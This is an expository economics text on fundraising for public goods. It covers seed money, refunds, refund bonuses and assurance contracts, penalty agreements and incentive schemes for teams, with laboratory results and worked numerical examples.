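In late 1999, List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money in a real campaign, the University of Central Florida's fundraising for a new centre for environmental policy. They wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. The letters said that the centre had already obtained 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Two groups received each version, and the letters to one of them also promised a refund if the group missed its target.

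| Seed money | Each group still had to raise | Gifts from 1,000 letters | Total given by the two groups | Gifts over $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 37 | $581 | 13 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 64 | $1,668 | 36 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 82 | $3,260 | 69 |

Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% increased total giving more than fivefold. More people gave, and the average gift was larger. Gifts under $10 fell from 21 to 6, so small gifts to a nearly finished drive don't explain the increase in donors. Both groups with the largest seed raised enough for their computer, while the other four fell well short.

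This is strong evidence that a larger seed raises later gifts, but it doesn't fit Andreoni's explanation very well. His model predicts that a group gives either nothing or at least enough to buy the computer, but gifts rose steadily with the seed, and four groups gave some money but not enough to buy it. The largest single gift was $250 and no other exceeded $100, so probably nobody would have paid the last $1,000 alone. If so, nobody giving was still an equilibrium even with the largest seed.

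Seed money made about as much difference in the groups with a refund as in those without. This is a bigger problem for the theory, which implies that seed money should make no difference to donors who will get their money back if the drive fails, because they risk little by giving.

List and Lucking-Reiley think Vesterlund's explanation is more promising. Recipients had no way to judge the new centre, and they could have taken the money already raised as a sign that someone who knew it well thought it worth funding. Her model has only two levels of quality, so it can't produce a steady rise in giving, but a version with more levels might. The letters also didn't say who had provided the seed money, so the explanation works only if recipients assumed that an informed donor had given it.

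Donors may also have taken the seed as a guide to how much to give. But they could just as well infer from a large seed that little more is needed and a small gift is enough. The explanation is also unclear in field studies without a target. In one cited by Bracha and colleagues, researchers changed the money on view in an art gallery's donation box, and visitors gave more on average when others appeared to have given larger amounts. Fixed costs can't explain this, but visitors may have been copying others or judging the gallery's worth from what others gave.

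Raising the seed from 10% to 67% of a computer's price took $1,700 more per computer and brought in about $1,340 more in gifts, so the larger seed pays off for a charity only if it comes from a donor who would not otherwise have given the charity that money. List and Lucking-Reiley had no group without seed money, so they couldn't tell whether a 10% seed is better than none. They expect gifts to fall again as the seed approaches the whole price.

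### Should the strongest contributor go first or last?

A seed gift usually comes from someone who can afford to give more than the other contributors. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) examines whether such a person should start a project or complete it.

In an experiment in Venice, 360 people played in groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. Three members received 48 tokens each per round, and the fourth, the star, received 76. A kept token was worth 2 points to its owner. The group could choose among 12 projects, and a project succeeded if it collected 132 tokens. Every member then received 1 point per token collected, plus a bonus that depended on the project. Tokens given to a project that fell short were lost.

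One project paid the star the highest bonus. In some groups the other three members shared a single favourite, and in others they had three equally good favourites, so there was no obvious one to agree on. The star decided before, after or at the same time as the others. Whoever decided later could see how much each project had already received.

| Favourites of the other three | Star first | All at once | Star last |
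|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally good | 76% of rounds succeeded | 48% | 63% |
| One | 71% | 59% | 79% |

Going first works best when the others don't know which project to back. The star's gift points them to one, usually the star's own favourite. In that version, 60% of rounds ended with the star's favourite and 16% with one of the others'. When the other three share a favourite, they don't need this guidance, and the star can wait to see how much is missing and pay it. The group then usually completes the project the three prefer.

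Fifteen groups played each version, so some of these differences are uncertain. The star clearly helped by going first when the others had three favourites. When they had one, the gain from having the star go last instead of deciding at the same time as the others was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.058). Average payoffs were almost identical whether the star went first (175.7 points) or last (176.2 points).

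These results support the coordination part of Andreoni's explanation, that people who can see earlier gifts are less likely to fail as a group to fund a project. They also show that donors may have to agree on what to fund as well as whether to give. Early gifts could not have worked by proving a project's quality, because everyone already knew what each project paid.

The members' contributions are harder to reconcile with theories of self-interested giving. Suppose the other three have put 56 tokens into their favourite, which pays the star a bonus of 21. The star earns 153 points by giving all 76 tokens to complete it and 152 by keeping them, so in a single round the others could leave the star to give 76 of the 132 tokens. A star who goes first could give nothing, since the other three would each gain by giving 44. Neither usually happened. In successful rounds, stars gave 50 to 61 tokens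 on average when they went first and 48 to 61 when they went last, while the others gave 27 to 36 each. Reciprocity may explain this, but members may also have avoided taking advantage of each other because they played 12 rounds together.

Corazzini and colleagues recommend seed money when donors are scattered among many causes, and a large donor's promise to match other gifts when donors already agree on one. The experiment supports the advice on seed money better than the advice on matching, because the stars who went last made no promise beforehand and the others had to guess whether they would give. A matching donor commits in advance, much like Samejima's partner who promises to make the last payment. That assurance might work better than leaving the others to guess.

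## Pledges, refunds and bonuses

A fundraiser can promise to return everyone's money if the drive falls short, instead of finding a large donor to reassure the others. Most crowdfunding sites work this way. Someone posts a project with a target and a deadline, and the site collects the pledges only if they reach the target. By 2016 Spacehive, a British site for community projects, had raised £5 million for more than 150 projects, according to *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016).

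### What a refund changes

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for refusing to help build a dike. First, if people build the dike, someone who helped gains 900 and someone who stayed at home gains 950. Second, if too few people help, the river floods anyway and those who worked lose 100. A mayor can remove the second reason by starting work only when enough people have gathered, but someone who stays at home still earns 50 more whenever the others build the dike without them. To remove the first reason as well, the mayor has to announce that work will start only if everyone comes.

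Suppose five neighbours each value a jetty at 30. It costs 100 and each can pledge 20 or nothing, so it can be built only if all five pledge. If they all do, each gains 10, and anyone who dropped out would lose that gain.

But suppose Vera expects Will and Xena to refuse. Her pledge can't save the drive and she would get it back, so she ends up with 0 either way and has no reason to pledge. Any outcome in which at least two people refuse is therefore an equilibrium. There are 26 such outcomes and only one in which the neighbours get their jetty. Without refunds there are two equilibria, everyone paying and nobody paying, because a person who expects the drive to fail keeps their money. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, proved that when everyone makes a definite choice, adding a refund preserves every existing equilibrium and can create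 others. They also found that when people choose at random, more of them contribute on average with a refund.

The failures are fragile in that pledging never leaves Vera worse off than refusing, and leaves her better off if the other four pledge. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) applies a similar argument to drives that accept pledges of any size. If people never choose a pledge when another would always do at least as well for them and sometimes better, and they allow for small mistakes by the others, the group funds every worthwhile project. The result does not determine who pays. The neighbours could pledge 20 each, or three could pledge 30, one 10 and the fifth nothing. If Vera can convince the others that she will pledge nothing, she still rides free.

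The argument also holds only if pledging takes no effort or money. If Vera has to walk to the town hall to sign, she stays at home when she expects failure, and so do the others. The only equilibria are then that everyone pledges or that nobody does.

Uncertainty about the cost makes matters worse. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) finds that it can leave a single, inefficient equilibrium. Suppose two people each value a good at 30 and its cost is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 60, so the good is always worth buying. Each pledges 10, because a larger pledge would raise the chance of success by too little to justify paying more whenever the drive succeeds. The drive succeeds a third of the time. If five people each value the good at 30 and the cost is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 150, each pledges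 5 and the drive succeeds a sixth of the time.

Laboratory results on refunds are mixed. In Bagnoli and McKee's *Voluntary Contribution Games* (1991), everyone knew the target and what the good was worth to each member, and groups behaved much as Bagnoli and Lipman predict. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009), groups that played only once often failed to coordinate, and imposing a target was at best useless and often harmful, whatever share of the money people got back. Jacobson and Spraggon's *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) used a good that paid something for every contribution and more above a threshold. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly. Letting people decide afterwards whether to take their money back worked relatively poorly. In the University of Central Florida's appeal, List and Lucking-Reiley found that promising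 a refund raised giving by about 20%, far less than a larger seed gift did.

### Paying people when the drive fails

Tabarrok's remedy, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, is to pay people who pledge to a drive that fails. Economists now often call the payment a refund bonus. Suppose an entrepreneur offers the five neighbours the same deal as before, but promises that if the drive fails, everyone who pledged will also receive 2.

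| Pledges from the other four | Vera's payoff if she pledges | Vera's payoff if she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

Pledging is now better in both rows, so Vera doesn't have to guess what the others will do. The same is true of her neighbours. All five pledge, the jetty gets built and nobody collects a bonus. Expecting the project to fail no longer makes it fail, because anyone who expects failure wants to pledge and collect the bonus of 2.

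The entrepreneur funds the bonus and recovers the cost through the price. If the neighbours never make mistakes, the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus, which can be tiny as long as it makes signing worth the trouble. If each neighbour accidentally fails to pledge 5% of the time, the drive succeeds 77% of the time and the entrepreneur pays out 1.76 in bonuses on average. Charging 20.46 instead of 20 covers this.

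An entrepreneur without competitors would charge far more, because pledging stays the best choice at any price below 30. The entrepreneur could collect almost 150, build the jetty for 100 and keep nearly all the gain. Tabarrok expects rival entrepreneurs to push the price back towards 20.

### When the drive doesn't need everyone

Suppose four pledges of 25 are enough. If three of the others pledge, Vera gains 5 by joining them and nothing by declining. If all four of the others pledge, she gains 30 by declining and 5 by joining. Pledging is therefore no longer best in every case. In equilibrium, exactly four people pledge and the fifth rides free. If they pledge in turn, the first person declines and the other four pay, as in the general game with *n* players and *k* payments.

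If the five people decide at the same moment, nobody knows who the free rider will be. In one equilibrium, they all pledge with the same probability, which makes pledging and declining equally attractive. Without a bonus this probability is 44%, and the drive succeeds only 13% of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody pledges. A bonus of 2 eliminates that second equilibrium and, in the first, raises the probability of pledging to 58% and the success rate to 30%. The drive still fails most of the time, mainly because of free riding.

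A developer who needs land from several owners faces a similar problem, because owners who hold out can earn more than those who sell. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas recreated this problem in the laboratory, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). By the second half of the sessions, owners who were offered a refund bonus made 35% more sales than owners without one, and the developer reached the required number nearly twice as often.

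The free-riding problem disappears if the entrepreneur can keep non-payers out, though the jetty is then no longer a public good. If only people who pledged may use it, declining always earns Vera nothing, so pledging is best however many pledges the drive needs.

### When nobody knows what the good is worth to others

In the jetty example, the entrepreneur knows that everyone values the jetty at 30. Tabarrok also studies a group in which each person's value is private. Suppose the good costs nothing to produce and each value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In a large group, the most profitable contract requires pledges from about half the people. People pledge if they value the good at more than one half, and the drive succeeds about half the time. The bonus has to be about as large as the price, so a pledge is a bet at roughly even odds on whether the drive will succeed.

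Even so, the contract raises little money. The entrepreneur's expected profit, after paying the bonuses, is the pledgers' lowest value times the required number of pledges times the probability of getting exactly that number. Every pledger is indispensable only when the number is exact, and being indispensable stops them from free riding. An exact match becomes less likely as the group grows. The expected profit is about 2 with 100 people, for whom the good is worth 50 in total, and about 20 with 10,000 people, for whom it is worth 5,000.

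Tabarrok described this profit as proportional to the size of the group. The LessWrong forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that the profit grows only with the square root of the group's size, which agrees with these figures. It concludes that such contracts can't raise much money unless the fundraiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that entrepreneurs could use these contracts to build bridges, harbours and canals. That is plausible where a few known parties would each gain a lot, such as the firms along a canal. When the public is large and nobody knows how much each person values the good, the contract faces much the same difficulty as Mailath and Postlewaite's planner, because one person's pledge almost never decides the outcome. Tabarrok makes clear in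 his 1998 article that the contract addresses how to get people to contribute, not how to find out what they would pay.

### Bonuses that grow with the pledge

A fixed bonus suits a drive in which everyone pledges the same amount. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014), people choose how much to pledge and, if the drive fails, share a pool of money in proportion to their pledges.

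Suppose the jetty is worth 50 to Vera, 40 to Will, 30 to Xena, 20 to Yusuf and 10 to Zoe, or 150 in total. The cost is still 100, and the fundraiser sets aside a bonus pool of 50. Total pledges can't settle below 100, because anyone could then raise their pledge slightly, get it all back and take a larger share of the pool.

Suppose the pledges reach exactly 100 and Vera's is *x*. She gains 50 − *x* if the drive succeeds. If she lowered her pledge by a penny, the drive would fail and she would receive about *x*/100 of the pool, or 0.5*x*. She won't lower her pledge only if 50 − *x* is at least 0.5*x*, so *x* can't exceed 33.33, or two thirds of her value. The others can't pledge more than two thirds of their values either. The five limits add up to exactly 100, so the pledges must be 33.33, 26.67, 20, 13.33 and 6.67. Each person pays in proportion to their benefit, which is the Lindahl allocation.

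A smaller pool of 20 lets people pledge up to five sixths of their value, a looser limit, so many ways of dividing the cost are equilibria and some neighbours can still leave more of it to others. With a pool of 60, the limits add up to only 93.75, which is less than the cost. Someone would then always rather collect a bonus than complete the drive, so it can't succeed. In general, the pool must not exceed the good's total value minus its cost (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*).

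The fundraiser therefore doesn't need to know what the jetty is worth to each neighbour, only a good estimate of the total. If the estimate is too low, it leaves open how the neighbours will split the cost, and if it is too high, the drive fails. Cason and Zubrickas tested the rule in the laboratory with people who pledged at the same time. On the whole, people responded to the bonuses as predicted. They made mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them less, a pattern economists often see in experiments.

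### Getting people to pledge early

Fundraising drives usually stay open for weeks, and people can watch the total rise. A person who waits may find that others have already pledged enough. A pledge made on the last day earns the same bonus as one made on the first, so the bonus gives nobody a reason to pledge early. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) argues that with Zubrickas's rule everyone waits until just before the deadline, so projects fail.

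In 2016 Praphul Chandra, Sujit Gujar and Y. Narahari proposed paying larger refunds for earlier pledges. They borrowed the method from prediction markets, in which people trade securities that pay out if a given event happens. Each pledge buys securities that pay 1 unit of money each if the fundraising drive fails and nothing if it succeeds. The price rises with every security sold, so a pledge of the same size buys more if made earlier.

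Suppose the five neighbours again each value the jetty at 30 and pledge 20. The price of a security starts at 0.50 and follows a formula common in prediction markets, here set so that the bonuses cannot total more than 13.86.

| Order of pledge | Securities bought with 20 | Bonus if the drive fails | Price of the next security |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29.80 | 9.80 | 0.82 |
| Second | 22.66 | 2.66 | 0.93 |
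| Third | 20.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fourth | 20.32 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

If Vera lets one neighbour pledge before her, her possible bonus falls by 7.14. Even the first pledger gains more if the drive succeeds (10) than if it fails (9.80), so nobody wants it to fail. To keep it that way, the first bonus has to stay below 10, which limits how much the fundraiser can reward early pledges.

Requiring people to buy securities makes donating complicated. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) shows that simpler formulas for the refund bonus also work, provided that the bonus is larger for bigger and earlier pledges.

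Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested an even simpler rule, which pays a bonus only on pledges made in the first half of the drive. Students at Purdue University played in groups of ten. Each privately learned what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and the group had two minutes to raise 300. They could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw a pledge, and they saw every pledge as it arrived. Two projects with different bonus rules were always open at once. Any bonus was 20% of the amount pledged.

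| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a drive failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average total at half-time | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Average bonus bill per drive | 0 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Fundraiser's average surplus if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Fundraiser's average surplus if it costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

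Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between the two success rates could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the fundraiser much less.

As predicted, students delayed when they could earn the bonus at any time. In 94% of those drives, the total came close enough to 300 that some student would have gained by paying all the rest alone. Half of these drives took at least 110 of the 120 seconds to reach that point, which left little time for anyone to act. With the early bonus, the median was 58 seconds. Reaching that point ten seconds sooner made success about 8% more likely. Despite the delay, the bonus at any time funded many more projects than no bonus.

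Early pledges also mattered when there was no bonus, which is harder to explain. Kessing's argument that early payments encourage later ones doesn't apply to these refundable pledges, because an early pledge lowers what the pledger will give later by as much as it lowers the remaining bill. In theory, the timing of pledges shouldn't affect the chance of success. But in the experiment, drives that had no bonus and started slowly usually failed, and students were less likely to pledge in the second minute if others had pledged little in the first. Cason and colleagues conclude that people cooperate when they see others cooperating. A bonus starts this process by giving people a selfish reason to pledge. In failed drives, 22% of students pledged nothing without a bonus, compared with 8% with one.

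Whether bonuses pay for themselves is less certain. A fundraiser who sets the target above the true cost keeps the difference when a drive succeeds and can use it to pay bonuses when other drives fail. The average surplus was slightly higher with the early bonus than with no bonus when the project cost 273, and 6.4 higher when it cost 250, but both gains are small compared with the margin of error. The bonus available at any time left the fundraiser worse off in both cases.

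Every project in the experiment was worth at least 469 in total, so the experiment couldn't show what bonuses do for bad projects. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), the same three economists argue that offering a bonus can be a sign that a project is good. A founder with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus, so they are more willing to offer one. Investors who understand this put their money into projects with bonuses. The reasoning resembles Hermalin's account of the leader who works first.

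### Refunds when people pledge in order

Refunds and visible pledges both reduce the fear of wasting money, so a fundraiser who already offers one may gain little from the other. Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, tested combinations of refund rules and contribution order in the laboratory with a threshold good. Whatever the refund rule, groups came closer to the efficient outcome when members contributed in turn than when they contributed at the same time. A full refund clearly helped only the groups whose members contributed at the same time.

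Backward induction suggests why. Suppose the five neighbours value the jetty at 30 each and take turns, each giving any amount once. Zoe, who goes last, will pay up to 30 to complete the jetty. Yusuf knows this and will pay up to 30 to bring the remaining cost down to an amount she will cover. The same reasoning applies to each earlier neighbour, so Vera gives nothing, Will gives 10 and the last three give 30 each. Being able to get their money back doesn't change the calculation, because nobody expects the project to fail. Refunds matter in Admati and Perry's game because partners can have another turn, and a partner who has made a non-refundable payment can end up covering more of the cost.

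The same calculation leaves the last three with no gain. In other experiments, later players have often refused such lopsided deals. A refund returns Will's 10 if Zoe refuses, but it doesn't give her a reason to accept. She may even feel freer to refuse, because the refund means her refusal doesn't hurt people who have already paid. This might be why refunds helped less when people went in order, although the overall results can't show whether it is.

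### Penalties agreed in advance

People can also agree beforehand to penalise anyone who fails to contribute. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) studies agreements under which anyone who doesn't cooperate loses some of their payoff, and nobody else receives it. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing therefore saves a suspect one year if the other stays silent and five years if the other confesses. If they agree in advance that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years, staying silent is better in both cases, so neither confesses and neither serves the extra years.

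The same method works for a public good. In Ann, Ben and Cara's first game, a payment of 1 returned 0.50 to each of the three, so each person was 0.50 better off not paying. Suppose they agree that anyone who keeps their money will lose 0.60. Each is then 0.10 better off paying, whatever the others do and whoever goes first. All three pay and gain 0.50 each. In general, the penalty has to exceed the most that a person could gain by not contributing.

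If the agreement bound only those who signed, Cara could stay out, let Ann and Ben pay, and gain 1 instead of 0.50. Fligler therefore makes the agreement take effect only once everyone has signed, so that staying out earns her nothing. He slightly overstates the result when he concludes that signing is strictly the best choice. If Ann and Ben both refuse to sign, Cara gets the same whether or not she signs, and the same holds for each of the others. Everyone refusing is therefore an equilibrium, as it was for the money-back pledge. A small bonus for those who sign an agreement that fails would remove this equilibrium.

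Fligler extends the method to threshold goods whose contributors get a refund if the total falls short, and reduces the penalties so that nobody ends up worse off than without the agreement. He compares his contracts with a 1999 scheme by James Andreoni and Hal Varian, in which each player offers to pay the other for cooperating. Those payments can take a large part of a player's gain, while Fligler's penalties cost the players nothing because nobody incurs them.

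The penalty works only if people believe they will have to pay it. Someone must know who contributed, which a running total doesn't reveal, and must collect the penalty after the fact, when the lost contribution can't be recovered and destroying money helps nobody. Ann and Ben might prefer to share Cara's 0.60 penalty. But if the penalty were 2 and they shared it, each would receive 1 and lose only 0.50 when she didn't contribute, so they would have a reason to stop her from contributing. Some people may also be unable to pay. Fligler suggests treating the penalty as a debt if everyone accepts this before signing, which in practice requires a court to enforce it.

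Refund bonuses are easier to enforce than penalties, which require a deposit or a binding debt from every contributor. Tabarrok assumes that entrepreneurs honour the bonuses for the same reason that lotteries pay out their prizes. In the jetty example the entrepreneur can owe at most 8, which a third party could hold until the drive closes. A deposit can still be useful because it can be smaller than the contribution (0.60 against 1 in the three-player game). It also works when the contribution is something nobody can hand over in advance, such as a week's labour.

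## Paying contributors when the project succeeds

A refund bonus pays contributors when a project fails. Business partners more often pay themselves out of what a successful project earns, but this doesn't solve the free-riding problem.

Suppose Asha and Boris run a workshop. Each unit of work earns 10, and doing *e* units costs a person *e*²/2. The efficient amount is 10 units each, where the last unit costs as much as it earns. Together they would then earn 200, which leaves 100 after the cost of their work. But if they split the earnings equally, each receives only 5 for each unit they do, so each does 5 units and together they have 75 left after costs. Under any fixed split, at least one of them receives less than 10 for each extra unit and so does fewer than 10 units.

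Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that if partners choose their effort at the same time and can see only their joint output, no rule that always divides all their earnings among them leads to efficient work. This holds even if the rule includes fines or payments that jump when earnings reach a certain level.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the reasoning. If Asha does 9.9 units instead of 10, the workshop earns 1 less and she saves 0.995 in effort, so her pay must fall by at least 0.995 to deter her. Boris could save the same amount by doing 9.9 units. Nobody can tell which of them did less, so his pay must fall by at least 0.995 too. Their total pay must therefore fall by at least 1.99, although the workshop earned only 1 less. With *n* partners, total pay would have to fall by about *n* times the drop in earnings.

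The partners can avoid this result if they are willing to throw money away, as Cvitanić and Georgiadis's partners must when they finish late. Suppose each receives 100 if they earn at least 200, and both get nothing if they earn less. Asha then does her 10 units if she expects Boris to do his, because cutting back would lose her the whole 100. If they earn only 199, an outside owner could take the money so that they don't have to destroy it, and Holmström suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly different people an advantage over partnerships. But an owner who keeps the 199 would gain by bribing one of the workers to do slightly less. The rule also has equilibria in which Asha does 6 units and Boris does 14, which still leaves him a gain of 2, or in which both do nothing.

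Some groups can do without an outsider. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) studies partners who dislike risk. Under its "massacre" contract, all partners but one lose money when earnings are low, and the remaining partner collects it. If nobody knows beforehand who that will be, the gamble makes low earnings hurt the partners by more than the shortfall itself, even though no money leaves the group.

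Another way is to make the partners compete. In *Efficient Tournaments within Teams*, Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer assume that the partners can get a rough ranking of who worked hardest and base their shares on it. Suppose Asha's odds of ranking first are the square of the ratio of her effort to Boris's, so that doing 10% more work than him gives her a 55% chance. If the winner takes 75% of the earnings, both do 10 units. On average, each still receives only half of what an extra unit earns, but the extra unit also improves their chance of winning, which makes up the other half. If the ranking is less reliable, the winner's share must be larger.

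### Sharing the earnings when partners work in turn

If Boris starts after Asha has finished, he can see how much she did, but he may be unable to prove it to a court, in which case the partners can't write a contract that depends on her effort. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, nevertheless found sharing rules that depend only on the final output, always divide all of it, and lead to efficient work. Gershkov and colleagues explain that such a rule gives later partners a reason to reveal a shirker through how much they themselves produce.

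A rule for the workshop shows how this can work.

| The workshop earns | Asha receives | Boris receives |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 | Anything above 60 | The rest, up to 60 |
| At least 100 but less than 200 | Everything | Nothing |
| 200 or more | 100 | The rest |

If Asha does 10 units, the workshop has earned 100 before Boris begins. He receives 100 if he does 10 units and nothing if he does less, so he does 10 units and gains 50.

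Suppose Asha does only 9 units. If Boris then did his 10, the workshop would earn 190 and he would receive nothing, as if he were the one who had shirked. He could do 11 units to reach 200 and gain 39.50. But if he does nothing, the workshop earns 90 and he receives 60. Earnings can fall below 100 only if Asha has done too little, so Boris reveals her shirking by doing nothing. She then receives 30 for work that cost her 40.50. Her best choice is to do all 10 units and gain 50.

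After Asha has done 9 units, she and Boris might be tempted to replace the rule with a new deal, because Boris's work would still be worth more than it costs. He would want at least the 60 he can gain by stopping. Even if Asha kept everything beyond that, she would end up with 39.50, so the prospect of a new deal doesn't lead her to shirk.

Strausz's rules have the same advantages. Efficient work is the only equilibrium, nobody has to pay a fine out of their own pocket, and the rules survive renegotiation. Strausz also finds that they withstand noise and collusion and work when partners have incomplete information about earlier actions. Gershkov and colleagues describe a 1997 article in which Miller reached efficiency by having one partner observe a colleague and report on them, whereas Strausz's partners don't have to report anything.

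Lülfesmann's *Team Production, Sequential Investments, and Stochastic Payoffs* shows that two people who invest in turn can reach the first-best outcome even if the return on their work is highly uncertain. When one person's investment makes the other's more useful, a contract that gives each a fixed share of the return is enough. When one investment can replace the other, they need an option contract, which lets one of them choose later between terms they agreed at the start.

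### The cheapest rewards

Asha and Boris want to divide all their earnings, but a project owner who hires people would rather pay them as little as possible. In *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006), Eyal Winter worked out the lowest rewards that get everyone to work.

In his model, a project has *n* tasks, each assigned to a different person, and succeeds only if every task does. A person who works bears a cost *c* and completes the task for certain. A person who shirks bears no cost, and the task succeeds with probability *a*. People act in order and see whether those before them worked. The project's owner, called the principal, sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and promises each person a reward if it does. The principal looks for the smallest total reward for which the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is that everyone works.

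Suppose Celia designs a water pump, Dev builds it and Esme installs it. Working costs each of them 1, and a task succeeds half the time if the person in charge shirks.

Esme decides last. If the other two have worked, her work raises the success rate from 0.5 to 1, so she needs a reward of 2. If one of them has shirked, her work raises it only from 0.25 to 0.5, so she would need a reward of 4. With a reward of 2, she therefore works only if both of the others have.

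Dev knows this. Suppose Celia has worked. If Dev works too, the project succeeds. If he shirks, so does Esme, and the success rate falls to 0.25. His work therefore raises the success rate by 0.75, so he needs a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33. If Celia has shirked, Dev's work would raise the success rate only from 0.125 to 0.25, so he shirks as well.

If Celia shirks, the success rate therefore falls from 1 to 0.125, so a reward of 1/0.875, or 1.14, is enough to get her to contribute. The three rewards total 4.48.

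The same reasoning works for any number of people. If person *i* shirks, everyone after them shirks too, which makes *n* − *i* + 1 shirkers in all. The success rate drops from 1 to *a*ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹, and the cheapest reward for person *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *c*/(1 − *a*ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹).

At exactly this reward a person is indifferent between working and shirking, so the principal has to add a tiny amount to make working the better choice. Everyone must also see all the earlier choices, since a person who sees only some of them may not notice that someone shirked.

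Suppose instead that the three decide at the same moment. With a reward of 2 each, all three working is an equilibrium, but so is all three shirking. Someone who expects the other two to shirk would need a reward of 8, because working would raise the success rate only from 0.125 to 0.25. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) shows how the principal can remove the equilibrium in which everyone shirks. The principal offers one person 8, so that person works whatever the others do. The second person can count on the first working and needs only 4, and the third can count on both and needs only 2, for a total of 14.

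| Arrangement | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One person does all three tasks | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Three people work in turn | 1.14, 1.33 and 2 | 4.48 |
| They decide at once but can agree to work | 2 each | 6 |
| They decide at once and can't rely on each other | 8, 4 and 2 | 14 |

The gap widens quickly as the team grows. With ten people, the rewards total 11.61 if they work in turn and 2,046 if they decide at the same time and can't rely on each other. When people work in turn, each person sees what those before them did and knows that shirking will make the rest give up. The principal pays little more than the cost of the work because followers do most of the punishing. Giving up is in their own interest, as it was for Cara when the good needed all three payments and she refused to pay after someone else had refused.

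### Why the first person to work earns least

Celia, Dev and Esme do equally costly work, but their gains after subtracting that cost are 0.14, 0.33 and 1 respectively. Under Varian's sum rule, the first mover often does best by leaving others to provide the good. Celia can't leave the work to Dev and Esme, because they stop working if she does.

Celia's reward is low because her choice matters most. The formula sets each person's reward so that the reward times the difference their choice makes to the success rate equals their cost. Celia's choice changes the success rate by 0.875 and Esme's by 0.5, so the principal can get Celia to work for less. If the principal paid people in proportion to the difference they make, the order of the rewards would be reversed. The rewards measure how strongly each person is tempted to shirk, which is a poor guide to what they deserve.

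In the scheme's defence, nobody loses by taking part, and people may gain more than they would under another arrangement. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Asymmetric Treatment of Identical Agents in Teams*, studied two people who can choose how hard to work. When one person's effort makes the other's more productive, the principal asks them to work in turn. The person who goes first works harder, receives a smaller reward and ends up with less than the other, but in the numerical solutions still usually gains more than if the two had worked at the same time.

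The scheme is harder to defend once mistakes are possible. Suppose Dev and Esme each shirk by accident 10% of the time when they mean to work. Celia's work then raises the success rate to only 0.88, so she needs a reward of 1.32, while Dev needs 1.43 and Esme still needs 2. With Winter's rewards, Celia would expect to do worse by working than by shirking. She receives the smallest margin although she has to rely on two people who haven't decided yet, while Esme relies on no one.

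Celia would also lose almost nothing by acting on resentment, because the principal has set her reward so that working is barely better than shirking. In Varian's game, by contrast, students who refused a lopsided deal usually gave up some money. If Celia shirks in protest, Esme's expected gain falls from 1 to 0.25. A principal who expects this might prefer to pay everyone 2, which also makes working the only equilibrium and costs 1.52 more than the cheapest scheme. Rotating the order between projects would cost no more than the cheapest scheme and give each person an average gain of 0.49.

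Winter (2024), in *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production*, a lecture on the same theory, shows that a principal who can choose the order pays least by putting the people with the lowest costs last. Suppose the work costs the three people 3, 2 and 1. If they act in that order, the rewards total 8.10, and in the reverse order they total 9.81. Later rewards are a larger multiple of the person's cost, so the principal saves by applying the largest multiple to the smallest cost. This order makes the inequality worse, because the person whose work is easiest gains 1 and the one whose work is hardest gains 0.43.

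The most important tasks should also come last. Suppose a project has two tasks, and when the person doing a task shirks, one succeeds 25% of the time and the other 75%. The rewards total 2.56 if the 25% task, which is the more important one, comes second, and 5.23 if it comes first. Nobody acts after the last person, so only the direct harm to the project's chance of success keeps that person from shirking.

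### Increasing and decreasing returns

The pump project has increasing returns, and Winter's formula extends to any project of this kind. If *p*(*k*) is the success rate when *k* people work, and it doesn't matter which people they are, the cheapest reward for person *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *c*/(*p*(*n*) − *p*(*i* − 1)).

The denominator is how much the project's chance of success falls if person *i* and everyone afterwards shirk. Later people get larger rewards because more people have already worked by the time they decide. If everyone decides at once, the rewards are *c*/(*p*(*i*) − *p*(*i* − 1)), and each person counts only on those with larger rewards to work.

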